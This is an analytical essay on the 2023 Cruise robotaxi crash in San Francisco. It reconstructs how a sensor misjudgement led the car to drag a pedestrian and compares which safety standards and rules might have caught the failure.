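On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Cruise paid for two investigations, which it later filed with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). A law firm examined how the company had dealt with officials, and an engineering firm, Exponent, reconstructed the crash.

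| Seconds from contact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, when the taxi is about 6.6 metres from the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The taxi's computer sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again, to pull over |
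| By 5 | Remote staff connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided the first collision only if it had begun to brake at the moment she landed, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. But it also concluded that an attentive driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without looking, as the taxi did.

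Exponent found no sign that a hardware failure or software fault had contributed. The taxi detected the collision but misidentified where it had occurred. Just before contact, its laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The taxi would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map made it search for a better place to pull over.

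Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, identifies this as a case of functional insufficiency, the subject of ISO 21448. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also criticises the term *minimal risk condition*, the industry's name for the stable stop a driverless car should reach when something goes wrong. The risk need not be objectively minimal. For example, pulling over is sensible after a sensor fault but dangerous when the car has lost track of a person it has just hit.

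The table compares the rules and outcomes that might have exposed this before the crash.

| Rule or outcome | Would it have caught the second movement? |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262, on malfunctions | Probably not, because nothing malfunctioned in the usual sense |
| ISO 21448, on functional insufficiencies | Yes, if the engineers had considered a collision in which the car doesn't know where the person is |
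| MEASURE 2.6, on failing safely | Possibly, but a tester could have accepted pulling over as the safe way to fail |
| MANAGE 2.4, on overriding a system | No, because the taxi stood still for only a twentieth of a second |
| CISA's advice to keep a human in the loop | Yes, if it had applied to cars and required approval before moving; it appeared two years later |

ISO 21448 is the closest match, and it had been available for more than a year before the collision. Under MEASURE 2.6, a system should fail safely, especially when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge, which fits the taxi's situation well. But it doesn't direct anyone to consider the moments after a collision. ISO 21448 does provide a method for finding such cases, although a team could follow it and still miss this one. Exponent did not review Cruise's safety system as a whole, so its analysis can't show whether the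 engineers had looked for them.

A simple rule would have worked better than any of these documents: after contact with anything that might be a person, the vehicle must stay still until a human allows it to move. The taxi could have followed this rule without knowing where the pedestrian was, because it had correctly detected a collision and its software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. Koopman similarly recommends a brief wait for remote staff. In this crash, the remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened.

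The rule has a drawback, because driverless taxis that stop in traffic block buses and fire engines. Cruise had already had bad publicity for this, which Koopman suggests could have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. Engineers therefore had to weigh a frequent nuisance against a rare injury. A standard can require them to do this openly and with evidence, but they still have to choose.

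A conventional safety mechanism, a monitor designed to detect malfunctions, finally stopped the taxi that was dragging the pedestrian. The pedestrian's body held back the car, one rear wheel turned differently from the others, and the monitor slowed the car to a halt. It did not detect that a person was underneath. Without the monitor, the taxi might have continued for up to 30 metres.

Both investigations are limited as evidence because Cruise chose and paid the investigators and much of the technical detail is blacked out. Koopman, who worked from the same material, advises readers to assume that the documents show the company in the best possible light. The main finding is more credible because it is unfavourable to Cruise's design.

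### What would settle the question

The Cruise case is easy to judge in hindsight, so a fairer test would use designs whose weaknesses the reviewers don't already know. Researchers could collect the design documents of 20 machines that later injured someone because of a decision by a learned model, remove all mention of the accidents, and add the documents of 20 similar machines with clean records. One group of engineers would review them using the AI RMF, a second using the industry's safety standards, and a third using both. If the second group found 15 of the 20 weaknesses and the third found only 16, general frameworks could safely leave physical harm to the standards. If the second group found only five, the standards would need improvement regardless of what NIST did.

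Investigators could use accident records to estimate how much of the danger falls outside traditional functional safety. They would sort injuries by cause: a broken part, a program that departed from its specification, a model that worked as built but misjudged the situation, or an attack. Defenders of the established rules would be largely right if most injuries came from broken parts and faulty programs, but if most came from models that worked as built, certifying parts such as brakes would not address the main cause.

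This requires honest accident reports. US regulators already collect reports on driverless car crashes, and Cruise filed its first report the day after the accident. According to Koopman, neither that report nor a second one on 11 October mentioned that the car had dragged the pedestrian. A researcher who relied on them would have recorded an unavoidable collision caused by another driver.

Certification could provide a third kind of evidence. An independent assessor could approve a learned person detector at performance level d without a backup scanner, and publish the supporting evidence. Other engineers could then check whether the test photographs included kneeling workers, patterned vests and low winter sun, and whether the miss rate stayed below the limit over the next few million hours. Until assessors do this regularly, it is safest to assume that a robot's certificate covers everything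 except the model's outputs.
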